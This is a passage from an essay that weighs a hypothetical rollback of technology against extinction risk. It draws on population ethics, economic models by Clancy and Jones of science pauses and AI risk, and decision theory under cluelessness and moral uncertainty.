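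Most people find it hard to believe that those children's deaths should count for nothing. One response is to reject person-affecting views, as the total view does. It compares the total welfare in each world, whoever lives there, so a child who dies at six contributes less than one who lives to 80. Another is to say that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one in which people live worse lives is worse, even if they are different people. This principle works quite well for choosing between two vaccination policies, but it gives no answer in the case at issue, a rollback that would leave a tenth as many people.

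Some person-affecting views also count future lives that are bad for the people living them. On these views, it is wrong to create a miserable person, but there is no corresponding reason to create a happy one. If harsh enforcement made many lives worse than neutral, they would count against the rollback, and good lives in the rolled-back world would not make up for them.

### Less suffering or a higher average

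Some people would prefer humanity to stay roughly as it was in 2010 for ten thousand years or more, with no superintelligence and lifespans of up to about a hundred years. This would halt technology and undo a few recent advances. On the total view, it would probably give up an enormous future, but a view focused on preventing suffering might favour it, because a smaller and simpler civilisation would have fewer people to suffer and could never spread cruelty to other planets.

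Advanced AI could also lead to outcomes worse than extinction. One LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom compares normal life, very long life and death but leaves out the possibility that a powerful few use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader, who gives special weight to suffering, thought that humanity shouldn't launch superintelligence without good coordination and a plan. If such futures are likely enough, V₀ could be close to zero or negative for someone with these values. The ratio test would then not apply, because a higher chance of reaching the baseline future would be no benefit.

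One world can have less total suffering than another but more suffering per person. Someone who wants as few child deaths as possible would prefer the earlier world of 800 million people who kept their medical knowledge to today's world, even though each child in that earlier world would be far more likely to die. On the same estimates, a rollback that also lost the medical knowledge would be worse than today's world by both measures.

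A strict aim of minimising suffering also implies that a universe with nobody in it is better than a world that lasts for ever and is perfect except for one second of the mildest headache. Most people would choose the world with the headache, so they give happiness some weight. A defender of the strict view can reply that any real future could contain worse things than headaches, which is a reason to fear the future but doesn't explain why happiness should count for nothing. The strict view is also a poor argument for a rollback meant to save humanity, because a painless extinction would prevent more suffering than any rollback could.

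The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Population size has no value in itself on this view, so a fall from 8.2 billion people to 800 million through low fertility would not count as a loss. But the shorter and poorer lives would lower the average. At a neutral level of 2, the earlier midpoints were 303 WELLBYs per life in the baseline world and 151 in a rolled-back world with an equal chance of mild or harsh rule.

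Extinction can still be bad on this view, because it prevents lives that would have raised the average. Suppose, for illustration, that past lives were worth 75 WELLBYs on average (25 years at 3 points above neutral) and that any surviving future would be long enough to outweigh the past. Immediate extinction would then leave the average at about 75. If the rolled-back world were certain to survive and the baseline world had a chance *p* of surviving, the rollback would be better only if

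151 > 303p + 75(1 − p)

so *p* would have to be below one-third. Keeping the conditions of 2010 would do much better, because lives would be nearly as long and as good as they are now. The average view has its own odd results, however. It implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse whenever that person is slightly less happy than the average.

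## What published models of technology and catastrophe show

No economist seems to have published a model that estimates the net value of a full rollback. Several have evaluated smaller trade-offs between welfare and the risk of catastrophe, such as a single year without new science or a decision to use dangerous AI. They had to express income, health and the end of civilisation in the same units, as anyone judging a rollback must.

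### A one-year pause in science

Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes dangerous biology possible sooner. He supposes that, perhaps around 2038, small groups become able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature, and that everyone faces an extra yearly risk of death, *d*, from then on. A one-year pause in science would delay this "time of perils" by a year, but people would also lose the income and health that the year's discoveries would have brought.

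He introduces the trade with a thought experiment about a parent whose child will be born on the day the danger begins. The parent can't prevent the danger but can delay it by a year. Without the delay, the child lives through one more dangerous year, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never exist. If each life is worth *U*, the expected loss from the year of science is 2*dU*.

Only the grandchild benefits from the science, because discoveries spread slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a working technology in a rich country and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world.

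He assumes that a year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% in every later year. In his utility function, a healthy year at today's average income is worth 2 units, and utility rises with the natural logarithm of income. An extra 0.25% of income therefore adds about 0.0025 units, or 0.125% of a year's utility. For health, he notes that world life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years each year, and he credits science with 56% of that. The resulting 0.19 years is about 0.26% of a life expectancy of 72.8. The break-even risk d* is then

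2d*U = (0.00125 + 0.00261)U, so d* ≈ 0.2%

The parent should pause science if the danger kills more than 0.2% of people a year on average. Looking further ahead raises this threshold, as long as the benefits of science last. Counting great-grandchildren raises it to about 0.26%, because they share the benefits too.

Clancy's full model adds up the utility of everyone from now on, but gives each year 2% less weight than the one before. The 2% represents the yearly chance that something like advanced AI or a collapse changes the world so much that past trends no longer predict anything. The break-even falls to about 0.15% a year, or 0.13% in a version where medical progress gradually slows. A rate of 0.15% would mean one and a half times the world's 2021 Covid deaths every year, or losing half of humanity about once every 320 years.

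The tournament's forecasts are much lower. Clancy infers an added risk of about 0.002% a year from the superforecasters' answers and 0.04% from those of the biosecurity experts, of whom there were only 14. Assuming civilisation cannot end, the benefits of science outweigh its dangers on either forecast, although on the experts' forecast the dangers cancel more than a quarter of the benefits.

### Adding extinction to the pause

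Extinction changes the result, because one more year of danger is then one more chance of losing the whole future. Let *B* be the net benefit of a year of science apart from extinction, *e* the yearly risk of extinction once the danger has begun, and *V* the value of the future. If *B* and *V* are both measured in years of the whole world's present welfare, the year of science is worthwhile when

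B > eV

Clancy's results imply that *B* is only about 0.0215 years, or eight days, of the world's welfare, assuming slowing medical progress and using the experts' forecasts. Under those forecasts, *e* is about 0.0229%, so the break-even value of the future is roughly 0.0215/0.000229, or 94 years, compared with 95 from Clancy's exact formula.

| Forecasts | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even future, slowing medical progress | Break-even future, steady health gains |
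|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Domain experts | 0.0229% | 95 years | 472 years |

Someone who trusts the experts should prefer the pause if they think the future is worth more than a few centuries of present welfare. For someone who trusts the superforecasters, the future would have to be worth about 200 times that much. The choice can depend on the discount rate. Clancy estimates that a future much like the present, with incomes growing by 1% a year, is worth about 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4% and about 19,000 years at 0.05%.

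Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth, partly because the participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that scientists have already made the necessary discoveries, so a pause would come too late. He sees another even chance that faster science would end the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

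He declines to multiply this 6% by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience. The caution is reasonable, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the 6% justifies a pause. If science made no difference to extinction risk in the other 94% of cases, the 6% would justify a pause for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present welfare.

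His point about a pause coming too late applies less to a rollback. A pause would leave published discoveries available for someone to use, but a rollback would also remove the laboratories needed to use them.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

A pause in science gives up a little income and health. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines a much larger gain, from AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose the 1% only for illustration.

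Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts it at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption in every later year and puts 1% of the value of all those years at risk. It is worth having as long as

0.01 × v < 0.10

or v < 10. The length of the future cancels out, because both the gain and the possible loss apply to all of it. At the start *v* is 6, so AI is worth using. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

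How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and often measure it with γ (gamma). If *c* is consumption relative to today's American average, these two curves both give a *v* of 6 today.

γ = 1: u = 6 + ln c

γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c

On the first curve, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, by which time there is a one-in-three chance that AI has killed everyone. On the second curve, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American now. *v* then reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years, with a 4% risk that AI kills everyone in that time. If AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, people should stop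 at once on either curve, because 0.02 × 6 already exceeds 0.10.

Jones finds γ = 1 unappealing because, on that curve, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Most people would surely refuse such a gamble, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious curve for decisions about getting richer. That curve may not suit decisions about getting poorer.

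### Why longer lives justify more risk

In a second model, Jones considers a risk of extinction that people take once, when they first use the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

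| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption brings diminishing benefits, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the one before. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how many years people can expect to live.

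His simplest example has a fixed number of births each year and a fixed quality of life. Doubling life expectancy then doubles total welfare, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to people already alive when he compares 40 remaining years with 1,400.

Applied in reverse, the same reasoning counts against a rollback. Suppose a rollback permanently lowered life expectancy from 73 years to 50, with births and the quality of each year unchanged. Total welfare would fall to 68% (50/73) of its former level. Even if the rollback made humanity perfectly safe, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it were more than 32%. If medical knowledge disappeared and life expectancy fell to 25, that risk would have to exceed 66%. Poverty and fewer births would raise both thresholds.

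In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This second result calls for caution because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and with very little discounting that growth dominates the sum of future welfare. His example with a fixed number of births avoids this problem and still gives an acceptable risk of 50%.

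Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds that option to his model, along with economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks, because people then have a better alternative than giving up AI altogether.

Other models also let people choose which technologies to develop. New Things Under the Sun, Clancy's online review of research on innovation, describes an earlier model by Jones in which inventors work either on ordinary goods or on technology that saves lives. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people put more into safety as they get richer. This may already be happening, since drugs and medical devices have risen from about 2% of American patents to more than 10%. Clancy also describes a climate model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in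 which a carbon tax and research subsidies help clean energy overtake fossil fuels. After that, the government may no longer need to intervene. In that model people can eventually have both safety and growth, but only if a clean substitute exists.

### Spending on safety instead of stopping

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much people should pay for safety if AI development goes ahead anyway. Jones starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid a fairly small risk of death, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

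The figures that American agencies use for safety rules support the same conclusion. The agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of this risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

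Jones's calculation supports spending that much to remove a third of a percentage point of risk, even though it counts only people already alive. If he also counts a future population the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5% of GDP. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

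Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, without appeal to the distant future. They add that arguments based on the distant future go too far for a democratic government to use, because they imply that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for safety. A deep rollback would be a sacrifice of this kind.

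Spending of this kind is a narrow alternative to a rollback, and even 15.8% of GDP is small compared with losing nearly all modern income. But its value depends on how well the safety measures it can buy work, and if none of them would make AI safer, stopping would be the only protection.

### Counting population in past growth

Clancy's simpler model counts the people who would never be born because of a pause, while his version with slowing medical progress leaves them out. How much population matters to estimates of past progress is the subject of another paper that Jones co-wrote. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, measure economic growth on the total view. They ask how fast consumption per person would have had to grow, with a constant population, to be as good as what actually happened. The answer is

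welfare growth = v × population growth + consumption growth per person

where *v* is again the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A *v* of 3 means that 1% more people is as good as 3% more consumption for everyone.

Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year in 101 countries, while welfare on this measure grew by 6.2% a year. The measure also changes how countries rank. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but because Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%, Adhami and colleagues put welfare growth at 8.6% a year in Mexico and 4.9% in Japan.

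Since 1500, consumption per person has risen about 20-fold worldwide, and the paper's measure of welfare has risen about 3,700-fold. This doesn't mean that humanity enjoys 3,700 times as much happiness, since the measure can grow faster than total utility. If the population doubles and nobody's life changes, total utility doubles, but at a *v* of 3 the measure increases eightfold, because consumption per person would have to rise eightfold to be worth as much as the added lives.

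On the total view, a rollback that undid this growth would therefore lose far more than income statistics suggest. Adhami and colleagues don't claim that the total view is correct, and they say their accounting can't support policy recommendations because it leaves out how population affects things like pollution and the production of ideas.

### What carries over to a rollback

The break-even method works well for rollbacks too. The experts' extinction risk of 0.0229% a year adds up to about 2.3% over a century. Suppose a rollback removed all of that risk immediately, left the later future just as valuable and reduced the century's welfare by 60%, as in the earlier illustrations. It would break even if that later future were worth about 2,700 years of present welfare, compared with 95 years for Clancy's pause.

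The estimates in these models don't apply to rolling back technology, because losing two centuries of technology is not equivalent to losing a year of new science 200 times. If a year without science lowers later incomes by 0.25%, repeating that loss 200 times lowers them by 39%. A return to the technology of 1750 might lower them by 94%. During Clancy's pause, existing machines keep running, engineers continue to develop what scientists have already found, and technological progress slows by only a quarter. Clancy says his figure is closer to the value of a little more science, and that a permanent shutdown would slow growth very dramatically.

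For health, the same multiplication gives a plausible answer. Two hundred losses of 0.19 years would reduce life expectancy from 73 to 35, close to Sweden's 34 in the 1750s. The match is mostly luck, because the estimate applies the rapid gains of recent decades to the whole period and counts only the part of them attributed to science.

A further problem is that Jones's two utility curves agree about small changes but, because they bend differently, not about large ones. On both, losing 1% of consumption is about as bad for an average American as a 0.17% risk of extinction. The next table uses the curves to find how large an immediate risk a rollback would have to remove to make up for lost consumption alone. The second column applies the 1%-to-0.17% ratio to larger losses.

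| Consumption that remains | At today's price | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| A quarter | 12.5% | 23% | 50% |
| An eighth | 15% | 35% | No risk is high enough |
| A sixteenth | 16% | 46% | No risk is high enough |

The γ = 2 curve gives sensible results for rich people deciding whether to gamble on AI, but it also implies that life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Adhami and colleagues found that with γ at 2, an average year of life in 1960 would have had negative value in 84 of their 101 countries. They consider this hard to reconcile with estimates of how much people in poor countries value their lives.

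Clancy's utility function has the same problem at a lower income. It reaches zero at about 13.5% of today's world average income, so it also implies that life at a sixteenth of that average would be worse than death. The villagers who reported high satisfaction on cash incomes below $1,000 are good evidence against applying either function to incomes that low.

The population measure also fails for large changes. Suppose *v* starts at 2.7, the average that Adhami and colleagues found for 2019, and follows their main formula, which has the same shape as the γ = 1 curve. If the population shrinks from 8.2 billion to 800 million before consumption falls, the loss of population is as bad as a 500-fold fall in consumption per person. If consumption per person first falls to a sixteenth of its starting level, *v* drops to about zero, and the same loss of population then counts for almost nothing.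 The final world is the same in either order, so a measure built from small changes cannot give the whole change a single value. An analyst has to estimate total welfare in each world separately and compare the totals.

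## Working the comparison through and judging the result

To compare the totals of two worlds, an analyst needs a common unit, and a convenient one is the welfare of everyone alive today over one year. If nothing changed, the coming century would be worth 100 units. In the case below, a rollback that takes the whole century loses 60 of them through early deaths, illness, poverty and a smaller population, but cuts the risk of extinction during the century from 10% to 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that humanity's future ends on the same date in both worlds, so that a poor century replaces a better one instead of adding to the total.

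### One case in full

In the version kindest to the rollback, people later regain the same future and the danger never returns. The rollback then adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, and it breaks even when

0.09V = 60, so V ≈ 670

Someone who thinks that the future after this century is worth more than about 670 years of present welfare should accept the loss.

But this version requires people to regain advanced technology without its dangers. If the dangers return too, the rollback has only postponed them. The chance of reaching the later future is then 90% in both worlds, so the rollback loses 60 units without improving the chance of survival.

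If people never regain the technology, the risk stays low, but most of the future's value is lost. Suppose the permanent low-technology future is worth 40% as much as the baseline one. Its expected value is 0.99 × 0.4*V*, or about 0.40*V*, compared with 0.90*V* in the baseline world. The rollback fails at any value of *V*, and the shortfall grows as *V* increases.

A narrow restriction might lower near-term welfare by 5 units and cut the risk to 3%. It breaks even if the future is worth about 71 units (5/0.07). The rollback lowers welfare by another 55 units and cuts the risk by two more percentage points, so it beats both the restriction and the baseline world only if the future is worth more than 2,750 units (55/0.02).

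The table gives the expected total for each option, including the coming century.

| Option | Future worth 50 | Future worth 1,000 | Future worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline world | 145 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| Narrow restriction | 143.5 | 1,065 | 9,795 |
| Rollback, same future regained safely | 89.5 | 1,030 | 9,940 |
| Rollback, danger postponed | 85 | 940 | 9,040 |
| Rollback, permanent | 60 | 436 | 4,000 |

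A different option comes out best in each column, and a rollback does so only in the last, under the assumptions most favorable to it. Reasonable people could choose any of the columns, because the value of the future depends heavily on the discount rate and on whether people ever settle beyond Earth.

### Which inputs reverse the verdict

The next table starts from the most favorable version and changes one input at a time. "Never" means no value of the future is high enough.

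| Change | Rollback beats baseline above | Rollback beats restriction above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 2,750 |
| Rollback costs 20 units | 220 | 750 |
| Rollback costs 120 units | 1,330 | 5,750 |
| Baseline risk is 1%, and both options remove the same shares of it | 6,670 | 27,500 |
| Baseline risk is 50%, and both options remove the same shares of it | 130 | 550 |
| Restriction has an even chance of failing | 670 | 1,000 |
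| Rollback leaves a risk of 3% | 860 | Never |
| Regained future is worth 5% less | 1,480 | Never |
| Original danger has an even chance of returning | 1,330 | Never |

(A cost of 120 units would mean that life during the century was, on the whole, worse than nothing.)

Changing the cost of the rollback or the size of the baseline risk shifts the thresholds considerably, but someone who values the future highly enough still accepts the rollback. Small long-run shortfalls weaken the case for it more. The rollback is worse than the restriction at any value of *V* if the regained future is worth just over 2% less than the baseline one, or if the original danger has more than about a 22% chance of returning. Someone who values the future at 10,000 units therefore has little use for better figures on child mortality and much more need to know whether people would rebuild, and how safely.

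The baseline risk matters most to people who assign *V* a more modest value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about extinction from AI could make work on problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. The same doubts weaken the case for a rollback. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to the superforecasters' 1% has to value the future ten times as highly to accept a rollback.

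Forecasters disagree most about the worst outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Clancy estimates that the two groups differ by a factor of 140 on the yearly risk of extinction from new biology.

The restriction's row in the table favors the rollback, because it assumes that only the restriction can fail. If each had an even chance of working and did its full harm whether or not it worked, the future would have to be worth 5,500 units for the rollback to come out ahead. If the rollback's chance of working fell below about 39%, it would not come out ahead however much the future was worth.

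It's more realistic to vary the long-run outcomes together. Let *a* be the probability that the rollback is permanent, *b* the probability that the technology returns with its original danger, and *c* the probability that it returns safely. For the rollback to beat the baseline world at any value of *V*, it needs

0.396a + 0.90b + 0.99c > 0.90

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to c > 5.6a, so a safe return must be more than 5.6 times as likely as permanent stagnation. With a 10% chance of permanent stagnation, a 50% chance of a dangerous return and a 40% chance of a safe one, the rollback fails however valuable the future is. With chances of 5%, 45% and 50%, it passes if the future is worth more than about 3,000 units, but the restriction is still better.

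Even the permanent rollback can break even if the baseline risk is high enough. The threshold is 62.5% if the rollback removes nine-tenths of the risk and keeps 40% of the future's value. A restriction that removed 70% of that risk would still be far better, so the case for a rollback also requires a reason to think that restrictions would fail and a rollback would succeed.

### The same case for people alive today

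On a person-affecting view, *V* drops out, and a natural unit is a year of life for the average living person, who has about 40 left. Suppose that person would otherwise live exactly 40 more years. If a 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over the century, extinction has about a 4% chance of coming within their lifetime, and would take about 20 years from them on average, so the risk shortens their expected life by about 0.8 years. Cutting the century's risk to 1% immediately would give back about 0.7 years. A rollback that lowered the risk steadily over a hundred years would give back only about 0.1 years, so it would do existing people more harm than good if it made the rest of their lives even half a per cent worse.

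The restriction comes closer to being worthwhile. It would give back about 0.6 years to a person with 40 years left, but a 5% loss of welfare is equivalent to losing about 2 years, so the restriction would be worthwhile only if it reduced welfare by less than about 1.4%. Under Bostrom's assumption of a constant yearly death rate, some people live far longer than 40 more years and gain more from safety, but the restriction still does not justify a 5% loss of everyone's welfare. It would justify that loss if the whole danger fell within the next year or two. An instant rollback would then justify a loss of up to about 9%, but a rollback that took a century would come far too late.

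### Cluelessness about the long run

The comparison so far treats the probabilities as known. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely ignorant of what our actions will lead to, so we can't decide what to do based on consequences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau who told his successor that, as a boy, he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

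In *Cluelessness*, Greaves agrees that distant effects neither fade nor cancel out. Helping an old woman across the road slightly changes the timing of many other people's journeys, and therefore which children they conceive. The difference between one possible child's life and another's can easily outweigh the help. But Greaves denies that this affects the *expected* value of helping. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out in the calculation even though the real effects will not.

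Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence favouring any of them. He argues that the general principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", or one in ten if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because people rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial.

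Greaves thinks the serious problem is what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to expect one choice to be systematically better in the long run, other reasons to expect it to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is preventing child deaths from malaria. This changes the size of the later population, and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments concern different things, so they can't be treated as mirror images that cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

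A rollback is a clear case of complex cluelessness. It would remove weapons and laboratories, but also asteroid defences, vaccines and perhaps the wealth that makes people willing to pay for safety. It would also shrink the population and give its enforcers enormous power. Knowing more about any one of these effects would not settle how to weigh it against the rest.

Mogensen asks what a rational person should do if the evidence supports a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, they prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set. In the worked case with a future worth 10,000 units, the rollback's expected value is 840 units above the baseline world's on an estimate on which a safe return is certain, and 5,100 below it on one on which permanence is certain. Someone who can rule out neither estimate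 has no preference, and the rule permits either choice.

This conclusion should trouble opponents of a rollback as much as supporters, because it means the child deaths don't settle the matter. Mogensen similarly concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer buying malaria nets, which save a young child's life for about $4,500, to granting a sick child's wish for about $7,500. Nobody knows how either donation would affect the chance of human extinction, and even a tiny effect would outweigh the immediate benefits.

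Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the rule. Mogensen acknowledges that the rule also permits foolish choices about money. Suppose someone has very little idea how likely an event is. One bet pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, yet the rule allows the person to reject each bet in turn.

A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. Suppose the set includes a baseline risk of 50%, a restriction that does nothing, and a rollback that is permanent but still removes nine-tenths of the risk. With a future worth 10,000, the worst expected values are 5,100 for the baseline, 5,095 for the restriction and 3,840 for the rollback. The rule therefore rules out the rollback, but it also rules out the restriction, only to avoid losing 5 units in the one case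 where the restriction fails. Mogensen thinks that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers a more practical answer. She argues that we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't foresee most of any one action's effects. Keeping children healthy has a good record in many societies, whereas a worldwide rollback has never been tried. A supporter of rollback could reply that this record predates the worst harms of technology. That is a fair point, but it supports caution about particular new technologies much more than giving up vaccines.

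Greaves also notes that governments face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and people face it when they choose a job or decide whether to have children. Few conclude that they have no reason to choose one option over another. So cluelessness is a good reason to distrust a verdict that depends on a difference of one or two percentage points, but not to stop comparing the options.

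### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

A very large *V* also lets far-fetched possibilities decide the result. Mogensen cites calculations in which Bostrom values a reduction in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point at at least a hundred million lives. If there is even a 1% chance that people or digital minds will spread to other stars, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. On figures like these, any far-fetched way in which a rollback might help or hurt humanity's chances of survival would be enough to justify or condemn it, whatever its effect on near-term welfare.

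Yudkowsky called this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises a huge reward in return for the victim's wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest gives handing over the wallet a positive expected value. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes how many such hypotheses, each with a tiny probability, can threaten rational decision-making. But it also criticises the argument that an experiment is safe enough because its risk is small or comparable to natural risks.

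The best defence of following expected value anyway is that ignoring small probabilities also leads to bad decisions. Someone who disregards every risk below one in a million could accept a million separate risks of one in two million each, which together give about a 39% chance of disaster. The same person might refuse to wear a seat belt on a short drive.

The worked case doesn't depend on fanaticism, because a supporter of a rollback can fairly say that nine percentage points is not a tiny probability and 670 years of welfare is not an astronomical value. An argument is fanatical if its verdict changes only when the future is worth billions of units, or only because of possibilities with less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance. A simple way to check is to repeat the calculation without those values and possibilities.

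Fanaticism also supports a rollback less than it seems to. As *V* grows, the harm from the first century becomes negligible, but so does every benefit except the chance of reaching the best futures. By the ratio test, even a small chance that the rollback is permanent can outweigh a real gain in safety.

### Uncertainty about the moral view

Someone may also be unsure whether the total view or a person-affecting view is right. One approach is to multiply an option's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results. Suppose a rollback gains 840 units on the total view, as in the most favorable case with a future worth 10,000, and loses 20 on a person-affecting view. The rollback then has positive expected value for anyone who gives the total view more than about a 2.3% chance of being right.

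This lets the view with the larger numbers determine almost everything. It also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views, which is hard to justify when they disagree about what has value. A natural alternative is to act on whichever view seems more likely, but then someone who is 51% sure of one view ignores the other completely, however much is at stake.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves explore a bargaining approach in a paper announced in Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum post *A bunch of new GPI papers*. The approach treats moral views somewhat like negotiating parties. In the worked case, they would probably settle on the restriction, because it gives the total view 695 of the 840 units that the kindest rollback offers, and existing people lose far less than they would under a rollback. A party that wanted above all to reduce suffering might hold out for a smaller civilisation.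 The outcome also depends on how much influence each party starts with and what happens if they fail to agree, so the approach still requires judgement.

### Keeping options open

When the evidence is poor, waiting for more can be better than acting now. Suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a rollback would remove nine-tenths of it but lower near-term welfare by 60 units. People would later safely regain the same future, which is worth 1,000 units. Starting the rollback now gains 111 units if the risk is high and loses 51 if it is low, for an average gain of 30. Suppose instead that people wait for ten years of research that would reveal the true risk, and face a tenth of the century's danger in the meantime. Waiting gains about 47 units on average, because people would go ahead with the rollback only if the risk turned out to be high.

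If the future is worth 10,000 units, the rollback would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1%. Waiting for the research would then be a mistake, because the findings would have no value if they could not change the decision, and the delay would add ten more years of danger.

Waiting is also dangerous if most of the risk would come within those ten years, as people who expect superintelligence soon might think. A temporary restriction addresses that objection better than a rollback, because governments could introduce it sooner and lift it more easily.

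A supporter of rollback can argue that extinction is the least reversible outcome, since nobody would be left to change course, whereas a rolled-back society could decide to rebuild. This is the strongest argument for rollback based on keeping options open. But rebuilding would be slow and incomplete. It would not bring back the people who had died, lost skills might take generations to recover, and whoever enforced the rollback might not allow it.

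The libraries and spare machine tools that would let people reverse a mistaken rollback would also let them bring back the danger. A small trial would be much easier to reverse. Volunteers could live with the tools of 1750 and modern medical knowledge for a few decades, which would greatly improve the estimates of child mortality and life satisfaction. But the trial would reveal almost nothing about extinction risk, because the rest of the world would keep its weapons.

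### Testing for status quo bias

Almost everyone who judges a rollback has grown up with modern technology, and may prefer it only because it is familiar. This would be status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. As evidence of the bias, they describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift.

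Bostrom and Ord propose a test for such cases. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad should explain why its present level happens to be better than those on either side. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord developed the test for proposals to enhance human intelligence, but they intend it for any quantity that can vary continuously.

People who oppose a rollback and welcome further progress pass the test easily, because they think more technology is better. Supporters of a rollback also pass if they oppose further progress. The test is hardest for supporters of a halt, who have to explain why the technology of 2026 is better than that of both 2000 and 2050.

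One good explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord point out that the United States may have reason to keep its old units of measurement even though metric units are better. In the worked case, suppose that 20 of the 60 units lost in the rollback come from the transition itself, and that people already living in the rolled-back world could adopt our technology without any transition loss. They would gain 40 units and lose nine percentage points of safety, so they should refuse if the future is worth more than about 440 units. We should give up the same technology only if the future is worth more than about 670. Someone who values the future at 500 units can therefore consistently tell both societies to stay as they are.

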